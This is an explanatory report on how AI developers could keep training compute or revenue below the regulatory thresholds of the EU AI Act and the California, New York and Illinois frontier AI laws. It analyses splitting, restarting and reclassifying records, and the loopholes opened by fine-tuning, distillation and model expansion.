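# Gaming AI Thresholds by Splitting, Restarting or Reclassifying Records

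## What does it mean to game a threshold by splitting or restarting a record?

A threshold rule imposes duties only once a measured quantity passes a set level. Much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) works this way. The quantity is usually the computation used to train a model or the yearly revenue of the company that trains it, but a rule can also count test attempts or hours of use. Each entry in the count is a record, such as a training run, a test attempt, a chat session or a year's revenue. Someone games the rule by keeping the count below the threshold while continuing much the same activity. *Splitting* divides one activity into several records, each below the threshold. *Restarting* ends a record and opens a new one, so the count starts again. *Reclassifying* moves a record into a category the rule does not count.

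### What thresholds are for

No regulator can examine every AI model, so lawmakers need a simple way to pick out the few that deserve attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is currently the best measure for this. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. Because using more compute costs more, a compute threshold also exempts most small companies and universities.

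The link between compute and danger is weaker. More compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to bring stronger capabilities, and stronger capabilities tend to bring more risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter, then test the model to decide which safeguards it needs. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues largely agree in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but Heim is also a co-author of that paper, so it isn't independent support.

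The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which providers have the resulting duties. According to the Commission, the provider must notify it within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack. The notice can be due before training ends if the provider can foresee that the model will pass the threshold.

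Illinois goes further on audits. Under its 2026 law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever comes later. (Since the 90 days run from when the developer *first* qualifies, one that dropped below the line and came back would apparently get no second grace period.)

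Staying under a threshold can save a firm money. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. It compares these costs with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to avoid the duties, and a strong reason to do so without breaking the law, which is why so much of this subject concerns conduct that is arguably legal.

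### Training compute and the stages of training

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is a count and not a speed; Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance that a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give an example: one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. For a whole training run, one method that the European Commission accepts is

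C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. If the number of chips changes midway, the developer works out each stretch separately and adds the results. Cutting a run into pieces therefore leaves the total exactly where it was. What can change is whether anybody is obliged to take the total.

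Compute accumulates over several stages. *Pre-training* is the large foundational run, in which the model learns general abilities from a broad body of data. These abilities are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset to fit the model to a task or style. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, the answers are scored (sometimes from human ratings), and the weights are shifted towards the kind of answer that scored well. *Distillation* trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for less compute. *Inference* is the further computation needed for each answer once people are using the model.

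Experts disagree about which of these stages to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning adds little compute and measuring again after every round of it would burden a great many developers. In the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training and at most about 14%, leaving aside one small robotics model. Those percentages date from 2024 and may not describe current models. Heim and Koessler also report that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which seems a fairly good reason to count them. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count more than pre-training. The EU total includes fine-tuning, and California's 2025 frontier AI law, known as SB 53, adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run, according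 to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

### The general form of the rule

Nearly all of these rules fit one pattern. Duties apply when

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > T

where x₁ to xₙ are the sizes of all the counted records that belong to one unit of account within one period, and T is the threshold. The unit of account is the thing for which the rule adds up records: a model, a company, a user, a customer.

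SB 53's revenue test shows every part of the formula. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the heavier duties as falling on frontier developers that, together with affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The unit is the developer plus its affiliates, the period is the preceding calendar year, the counted records are gross revenues, and T is $500 million. A group that earns $600 million, half of it through a subsidiary, exceeds the threshold. Without the words "together with affiliates", neither half would. Those words are an aggregation rule, a provision specifying which records someone must add together.

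Each way of gaming a threshold works on a different part of the formula. Splitting changes the unit, resetting changes the period, and reclassifying changes what counts. With T = 100 and a real activity of 120, the cases look like this:

| Arrangement | What has changed | Counted sum | Do duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record of 120 | Nothing | 120 | Yes |
| Two records of 60 under two names | The unit | 60 and 60 | Only if the rule adds the two units together |
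| 60 in December, 60 in January | The period | 60 and 60 | Only if the period reaches back past the new year |
| One activity of 120, with 30 of it in an exempt category | What counts | 90 | Only if the rule counts that category after all |

The activity is the same size in every row. Lowering T to 50 would catch every row, but it would also catch everyone whose total activity is only 55, and an operator could still evade it by splitting the activity into three records of 40.

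Whether dividing a training run avoids a threshold may depend on what the rule counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that each segment stays below a reporting threshold. The paper likens this to structuring payments to get around money-laundering controls. Suppose a run uses 120 units of compute, split equally among three providers. If each provider must report only customers who use more than 100 units, none has to report the developer. Under a rule that counts compute per model, the developer's record still totals 120 units, because there is only one model.

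Splitting is also only worthwhile if the parts are still useful. Two companies with $300 million each can earn what one company with $600 million did, so dividing revenue may cost little beyond legal fees. Two separate training runs of 60 units of compute produce two weaker models, which, for a given design and training method, cannot replace one model trained with 120. This is the main reason Heim and Koessler regard training compute as hard to circumvent. Their argument holds for a developer who simply trains less, but it is weaker for one who finds a way to combine the smaller models. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals that address this concern about several models below the threshold working together.

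A count that covers a fixed period, such as a calendar year or a month, restarts when the period ends. A total over a model's whole life has no such reset point. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, everything the provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run belongs to the same model, so the provider would have to begin what counts as a new model to restart the count. Continuity rules, which depend on an unbroken period or an unbroken chain of versions, are much easier to game by restarting. For example, a rule triggered by 100 consecutive days of operation does not apply to two stretches of 60 days with a day's pause between them, even though the system ran for 120 days out of 121.

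Every rule leaves something out, and a developer can exploit this by reclassifying its work. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, so work that moves from training to inference isn't counted. The AI Act exempts models that exist for the sole purpose of scientific research, and Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could present commercial development as research. But many records are in an exempt category because they belong there. In the European Commission's own examples, a model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the level at which the Commission would normally expect one to be. That classification depends on what the model can do, so a developer can't change it by renaming the model.

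### Evasion, planning and innocent non-coverage

Three companies could each have two training runs of 60, as in the earlier example. The first trained a coding assistant and, a year later, an unrelated model for hospitals, with different teams and customers, and nobody there considered the threshold. The second wanted a single large model for both markets, but learned that a run of 120 would bring extra duties and trained two smaller, weaker models instead. The third trained one model in two halves, recorded the halves as separate models, merged them afterwards and reported nothing.

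The company with the hospital model is an example of *innocent non-coverage*, because its ordinary work happens to fall below the line. So is the developer whose better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute, which Heim and Koessler describe as natural progress rather than active circumvention. The company that settled for weaker models engaged in *lawful planning*. It had the threshold in mind but stayed within the rule's terms, and it's hard to see why a regulator should object, since the more capable model was never built. The company that merged its halves looks like a case of *evasion*, meaning that it broke the rule and hid the fact. Whether it broke the rule depends on how the rule is written. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute behind merged weights counts towards the merged model, so the total is 120, and a provider that stays silent above the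 threshold risks a fine. The same conduct might be legal under a rule with no such provision.

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Conduct qualifies if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and makes economic sense, for instance because it saves compliance costs. In the terms used here, avoision is lawful planning that defeats the purpose of the rule. Under an anti-avoidance clause, which forbids or disregards arrangements made to stay outside a rule, such conduct no longer counts as lawful planning. To apply such a clause, a regulator has to show why the operator arranged things as it did, and can look for evidence in three obvious places.

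*Purpose* is the most direct sign of gaming. A memo that proposes two legal entities "so that neither reaches 100" would be enough to show it in most cases. Mentioning the threshold is weak evidence by itself, because careful, honest companies often write about thresholds. The European Commission, for example, expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life. A design change made after the estimate, with no engineering reason, would be stronger evidence.

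*Timing* can be evidence of gaming when records stop just short of the threshold, or when a new one opens as soon as the old one closes. A near miss on compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. A developer that reports 90 units of compute in good faith may have used anywhere from 63 to 117. A run of near misses from the same developer would be stronger evidence.

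Another kind of evidence is a *missing commercial reason*, where the regulator asks whether anyone would have arranged the work this way if the threshold did not exist. This test requires more than the economic criterion in Yew and colleagues' definition, which a firm meets simply by saving compliance costs, because the regulator ignores those savings and checks whether any other reason remains. Two subsidiaries with their own staff, products and customers clearly have such a reason, while two that share all of these and differ only in name do not. Training runs are less clear-cut. A developer might spread a run over several cloud providers because no single one had enough chips to spare, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) across continents by decentralised methods. Probably none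 of the three kinds of evidence is enough alone, unless it includes a memo that openly admits the purpose.

Little is known about how often any of this happens. In 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, and they built their list of strategies partly from precedents in other areas of law. Enforcement could not have revealed much by then either, because under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

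## How do AI laws add up training compute and company size?

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all start by adding up the training compute behind one model. They differ in how high they set the threshold, which compute they count and how early a developer has to calculate the total. The American laws also add a test for company size. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties for large developers under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2027 and 2028.

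The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the three American ones are 10²⁶. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the American number matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which imposed federal reporting requirements on models of that size. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the number now has legal force only in the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says "only a handful" of models have reached it so far, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

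### Estimating the compute of one model

Multiplying chips by hours, as in the formula given earlier, requires usage records from the data centre. A developer can also estimate compute from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Researchers often write N instead of P and call this the 6ND estimate. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more.

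For a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is over seven times the European threshold and a little under three quarters of the American one.

The European Commission accepts this method for some large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, putting the total parameter count into the formula would overstate the compute. D also has to count a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ operations, 164 times the compute figure you would get by counting the dataset once.

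### What the EU total includes

Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for a model's training but doesn't define it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest to defining it. The recital covers activities intended to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines also cover reinforcement learning, which the recital doesn't list, because they include any compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. Under the Commission's broader general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

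That rule covers synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and keeps one trillion. Writing a token takes only the prediction step, at about 2 operations per parameter, so the whole batch takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is four fifths of the European threshold before any training on the data begins. Counting only the tokens the developer kept would give 8 × 10²³.

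The Commission also lists compute that providers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as long as they only diagnose the model;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled;
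- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts at generating synthetic data.

The exclusion for failed experiments is hard to separate from the rule on discarded samples, because in both cases the developer throws something away. The difference seems to be whether anything apart from human knowledge reached the model. The 90 rejected samples helped to select the 10 that went into the training data, while a failed experiment only taught the developer something. By the same reasoning, a provider could probably leave out a training run that it abandoned completely. If it restarted from weights saved partway through that run, it would have to count the compute used to produce them, because the Commission includes the training compute of existing weights that a provider builds into a new model.

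Usually only the developer knows whether an experiment failed, so this exclusion is an obvious place to reclassify runs. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and method, so a developer that reclassified a productive run as a failed experiment would have to put the false description in writing.

The Commission uses a narrower total for the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which helps identify general-purpose models. This total counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. The same model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines, and a provider that quotes one must specify which.

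Improvements after release are a weak point in the European count. Recital 111 mentions only activities "prior to deployment", so a provider might argue that later fine-tuning doesn't count. The Commission reads the Act differently and expects providers to keep adding to each model's total after release. This seems more sensible, since otherwise a provider could release a model just below the threshold and finish training it afterwards. But the Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

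The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Stopping just short of the threshold is therefore less useful, but it still has some benefit. The stricter duties apply as soon as a model crosses 10²⁵, but they apply to a designated model only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

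### What the state totals include

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly identical terms. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same counting rule.

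All three states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward training compute. None sets a time limit, so a developer can't restart the count by waiting a year between stages. Switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic doesn't lower the total, because both count.

It is less certain whether synthetic data counts, because none of the three definitions mentions it. Suppose a developer spends 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations on training and another 8 × 10²⁴ on generating private training data. The Commission's method gives a total of 1.03 × 10²⁶. If a state counts only the training, the model stays below the American threshold. A state attorney general could argue that the definition lists what the total "shall include" without limiting it to those items, and that generating the data was part of training the model. It isn't obvious whether this argument would succeed.

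It is also unclear how to count compute for several models fine-tuned from one base model. Suppose the base run uses 90% of the permitted compute, and the developer then fine-tunes five specialised versions at 3% each. Each version totals 93% when counted with the base run, but all the work together totals 105%. The state laws count the compute used to train "a foundation model", which suggests a separate total for each version. The Commission takes a broad view of what belongs to one model, which suggests adding the five together, though its guidelines don't discuss this case. Adding them would catch a developer that deliberately spreads one project over several versions, but also one that makes five ordinary products, none of them more capable than a single version at 93%.

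None of the state laws sets a method for estimating compute or a margin of error, and none expressly requires a developer to report its total. A developer has to work out for itself whether it is covered. In the EU, a provider that notifies the European Commission should give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the number. The Commission can then check the estimate and the method for each provider that notifies it.

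From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, while the European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself through a delegated act.

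### One model before and after a later stage

In this example, the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier has finished its first run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Some months later, the same developer puts it through a long stage of reinforcement learning that uses another 4 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.12 × 10²⁶. The example assumes that the developer has no other frontier model and hadn't planned the second stage when it started the first, and that all four laws are fully in effect.

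| Law | After the first run (7.2 × 10²⁵) | After the later stage (1.12 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above the threshold: notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | The same duties continue for the changed model |
| California SB 53 | No duties | Transparency report at or before release; safety incidents reported within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No duties | Transparency report at or before release; safety incidents reported within 72 hours |
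| Illinois SB 315 | No duties | Transparency report at or before release; safety incidents reported within 72 hours |

The duties in the right-hand column apply to a frontier developer of any size. A developer that also meets the revenue test must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. New York and Illinois also require such a developer to file an ownership disclosure statement, and Illinois adds the annual audit.

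The result changes if the developer planned both stages from the start. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a frontier developer includes someone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, the developer in the example would qualify as soon as the first run began, when it had used almost no compute. If it also met the revenue test, it would need a published safety framework from then on.

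The outcome is less clear if the developer releases the model between the two stages. The transparency report is due when a developer releases a "frontier model", which the laws define as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. This model would have used only 7.2 × 10²⁵ by then, so the developer might count as a frontier developer even though the model it released did not yet count as a frontier model.

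The Illinois definition leaves out the words about intention and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough compute. A developer could argue that this excludes a run that hasn't yet passed the threshold. But that reading would give the word "initiates" almost no effect, because no training run has used 10²⁶ operations when it starts. A court might well read the Illinois law the same way as New York's and California's, but the wording of those two laws makes the point much harder to dispute.

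A rule about intention also needs evidence of what the developer intended. Plans for large training runs leave evidence such as budgets and chip reservations. Recital 112 of the AI Act reflects this, noting that training requires considerable planning and an advance allocation of compute. But one developer may not know whether it will need a second stage until it has tested the result of the first, while another might have decided long ago and put nothing in writing. Both would look the same until the second stage began. The total compute would then bring both within the state laws anyway, so the second developer would gain only a delay.

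If the estimate of 1.12 × 10²⁶ could be off by 30%, the margin of error the Commission allows, the true figure is between about 0.78 and 1.46 × 10²⁶. The European result is the same across that range. Under the state laws, an honest developer could fall on either side of the threshold depending on its estimation method, and it would have an obvious reason to prefer the method that gives the lower figure.

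### Whose revenue counts

New York and Illinois use the same $500 million revenue test as SB 53, with affiliates' revenue included. An affiliate is a person or company that, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same person or company as the developer.

Suppose a parent company owns two subsidiaries. Alpha trains frontier models, Beta sells software, and each earns $300 million a year. Alpha's own revenue is below the threshold, but the law adds Beta's, even though Beta has nothing to do with AI. The total of $600 million makes Alpha a large frontier developer. Putting a holding company between the parent and either subsidiary wouldn't change the result, because indirect control counts. Replacing the parent with one person who owns both companies wouldn't change it either, because they would still be under common control.

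Other arrangements are harder to judge because none of the three laws defines "control". A majority shareholder presumably has it, but an investor with 40% of the shares and a veto over major decisions might or might not. This could matter a lot for AI companies that have sold large minority stakes to much bigger technology firms, because adding one such investor's revenue would put even the smallest developer far above $500 million.

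The laws don't explain how to treat sales within the group either. If $120 million of Alpha's revenue came from Beta, simple addition still gives $600 million, but consolidated accounts, which cancel out sales between group members, would show $480 million. The phrase "annual gross revenues" perhaps favours simple addition, but it doesn't settle the question. In this example, whether Alpha has to publish a safety framework depends on which method is used.

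The parent could also sell Beta to an unrelated buyer. Beta's revenue would then apparently drop out of the sum, though the laws don't specify whether a company has to be an affiliate now or during the year when it earned the money. A genuine sale is lawful, even if the parent planned it to stay under a threshold, and often it has nothing to do with AI law. A sale to a friendly buyer who agrees to sell Beta back later is much closer to evasion, but an investigator would have to show that the parent never really gave up control.

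New York and Illinois also aggregate companies through their definition of "person", which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies without a common owner could therefore count as a single developer if they train a frontier model together, and their revenue would presumably be combined as well. SB 53's own definitions contain nothing similar. If Alpha and Beta were independent companies running a joint training project, they would be much more likely to meet the revenue test in New York or Illinois than in California.

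The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois help identify affiliates. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the preceding five years, which would expose some recent changes of ownership. But only large frontier developers have to file, so a group that had already divided itself into companies below $500 million would not have to.

### Which year counts, and why revenue?

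The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status changes only after a delay. A developer that earns $200 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028 becomes large on 1 January 2029. Throughout 2028 it has only the lighter duties, even if it passed $500 million in June. Likewise, a developer whose revenue falls from $600 million to $400 million remains large until the end of the year in which it fell.

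Counting revenue by calendar year can also split a busy period in two. Suppose a company earns $150 million in the first half of 2027, $300 million in the second half, $300 million in the first half of 2028 and $150 million in the second. It earns $450 million in each calendar year, so it doesn't qualify as large in either, although it earned $600 million from July 2027 through June 2028. A company could fall into this pattern unintentionally, but one that moved a large payment from December to January to avoid qualifying would be resetting the count. Both would qualify under a rule that added up revenue over any twelve consecutive months.

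Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the first version of New York's RAISE Act treated a developer as large if its compute spending passed $100 million in total and $5 million on any one frontier model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a frontier model normally had to cost over $100 million in compute, but a model distilled from one qualified at $5 million. The amended law replaced the spending tests with California's revenue test and no longer mentions distillation.

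Spending and revenue tests can give opposite results for the same company. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors and spends most of it on training may have almost no revenue. It would have been a large developer under the original New York test, but has only the lighter duties under the present one. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would become a large developer under the present test with its first frontier model. If the purpose is to find the companies doing the most ambitious training, spending seems the better measure. The original law also appears to have had no annual reset for aggregate spending, so a developer couldn't have dropped below the threshold by spending less in one year. Revenue is easier to check, because most companies already have audited accounts of it, whereas a developer with its own data centres has some freedom in deciding what an hour of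 computing cost.

### Training by contractors and partners

A developer may pay another company to do some or all of the training. Under the AI Act this doesn't change who is responsible. If company A has company B develop a model on its behalf, and A then puts the model on the market, the European Commission regards A as the provider. Later training that a contractor performs for A also belongs to the same model. Dividing the example model's two stages between the provider and a contractor would still give 1.12 × 10²⁶. (A company that modifies the model independently has a different test to meet, based on a third of the original compute.)

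When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Either way, the whole model has a provider, so the partners can't each claim to have supplied only a small part of the compute.

The state laws apply to a person who trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and they contain no phrase like "on its behalf". When a customer orders training from a contractor, the contractor does the training and the customer arguably initiates it, so perhaps both are frontier developers. A contract alone doesn't make the contractor an affiliate whose revenue is added to the customer's, so a small AI company doesn't become large by hiring a big cloud provider. In New York and Illinois, though, the state could argue that the two were acting in concert.

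The state laws mention affiliates in the revenue test but not in the compute test. If one subsidiary carries out the first run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company carries out the later stage, a lawyer might argue that neither has trained a frontier model. The argument looks weak, because the laws count compute for each model and expressly include the "original training run", without requiring the same company to have performed it. Adding "or its affiliates" to the compute test would remove the doubt.

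New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research. The exemption depends on the institution and its activity, so it wouldn't obviously protect a company that took over a university's model and trained it further for sale. The company would probably have to count the university's original training run. Otherwise, a commercial project could do its most expensive stage of training at a university and start its official compute record afterwards.

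### A longer window in a federal proposal

A bill pending in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would reportedly set much higher thresholds for company size, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over 36 months. The revenue threshold is ten times the one in the state laws. Alpha and Beta's combined $600 million would be far below it.

The 36-month period matters more to gaming than the size of the numbers. A developer that spends $4 billion a year stays under $10 billion in any single year but spends $12 billion over three. If the window moves forward month by month, delaying a payment from December to January doesn't help, because both months stay in the sum for years. To get below the threshold, a developer would have to spend less for a long time, either by training less or by finding someone else to pay for the training.

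How well such a rule would resist splitting depends on more than the two figures. If a developer had to meet both tests, a heavily funded company with little revenue would not be covered, just as under the state laws, but if either test were enough, the spending test would cover it. The bill would also need to specify whose spending counts. Two affiliates that spend $6 billion each over three years exceed $10 billion only if the law adds their spending together. If a cloud company supplies computing power in return for shares, there may be no ordinary payment to count.

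## Can counted compute stay low without the model becoming weaker?

A compute threshold rests on the assumption that a developer needs much more counted compute to build a much stronger model. If the developer can build the same model with less compute, or use compute that no rule counts, it can report its total accurately and never trigger the threshold's duties.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways counted compute could stay low without the model becoming weaker. It discusses Executive Order 14110, the AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so some of its legal analysis is out of date. Later laws closed only some of the gaps.

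| Route | Estimated effect | Main evidence | Position under SB 53 and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New general abilities above about 15% of the original training compute | A formula for pre-training | Counted |
| Reuse of an existing model | Up to about 10 times less compute | Small language models and reinforcement-learning agents | The teacher's training is left out |
| Expansion of a smaller model | 20 to 76% less compute | Small language models and an image model | Every stage counts, but the saving remains |
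| More computation at the time of use | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Mostly repeated attempts at maths and coding problems | Not counted |

### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has a model whose training compute was just below the threshold, and training a better one from scratch would exceed it. The developer could instead continue training the old model on general data, with an amount of compute that is also below the threshold. If the rule applies to each run separately, neither run triggers it, even though their combined compute would.

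Pistillo and Villalobos thought the executive order was unclear on this point. SB 1047 had a more obvious gap: it counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 closed that gap by counting later training whatever the size of the earlier model, according to the definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a narrower rule that would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several added together. Their reasons were that most fine-tuning is small and that there is too much of it to track. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

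The 15% comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. From the data in DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that the error varies by about 1% through chance, so they looked for a drop of 2%. Their version of the formula gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 2% drop therefore takes about 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

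This calculation shows when extra pre-training becomes detectable, but it doesn't measure fine-tuning, which can improve a model a lot with less compute. In three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, fine-tuning raised test scores while using under 10% of the training compute. They would answer that these were mostly gains on narrow tasks and that 15% is meant to detect new general abilities. But for a law about catastrophic risk, a big improvement at one dangerous task may matter more than a slight improvement at everything.

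A 15% threshold works even less well for reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and related methods to make a model better at working through problems. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published a critique of compute accounting with policy writers from Google DeepMind. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had additional reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a 15% rule would not have counted it.

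This comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI was guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and because o1 also spent more time on each answer, so training doesn't explain the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The 15% rule would have counted that run, but on this evidence, counting everything, as SB 53 does, looks safer than leaving out the first 15%.

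### Reusing an existing model

Distillation is the best-known form of reuse. Pistillo and Villalobos add two others from reinforcement learning. In *kickstarting*, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which can end up outperforming them. *Reincarnation* builds a new agent on the results of earlier ones. In each case, compute already used on an old model replaces part of what the new model would have needed.

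The estimate of a tenfold saving combines different measurements. In one set of experiments, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. With reincarnation, the saving was a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, but 2 to 5 when it had to do better. The lower range matters more to a developer who wants a model stronger than the one it already has.

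Some of the other examples compare model sizes, which are a poor guide to compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher. According to Epoch AI, training it took only 3% of the teacher's training compute, and it kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities. That saving is far more than tenfold, but both models were tiny by current standards and the student was slightly worse than the teacher.

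A developer could reuse a teacher model in two ways. It could start from a teacher below the threshold, but this gains little unless the student surpasses its teacher. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the smaller student. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden teacher "incognito".

SB 53 partly covers the second arrangement. Anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, even if they never released the model, so keeping the teacher in-house doesn't avoid that status. But if the student's own training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the student apparently isn't a frontier model, and releasing it wouldn't require a transparency report. The EU total and New York's amended RAISE Act leave much the same gap.

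Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either applying the duties to every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models. The first option seems better because it doesn't depend on whether the true saving is a factor of 2.5 or 50, but it requires the regulator to know which teacher each student was trained from.

### Expanding a smaller model

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a model that has already had some training. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch.

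A developer probably can't avoid the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 by keeping each stage of training below them, because both laws count cumulative compute. Pistillo and Villalobos think the EU total would include both stages, and adding parameters and training them looks like a "material modification" under SB 53.

Adding up the compute from every stage does not remove the saving itself. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and a model would take 120 to train from scratch. A 20% saving reduces that to 96 units and a 50% saving to 60, so the developer can count all the compute and still stay below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose a lower threshold for expanded models, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the United States or, to be cautious, 2 × 10²⁵.

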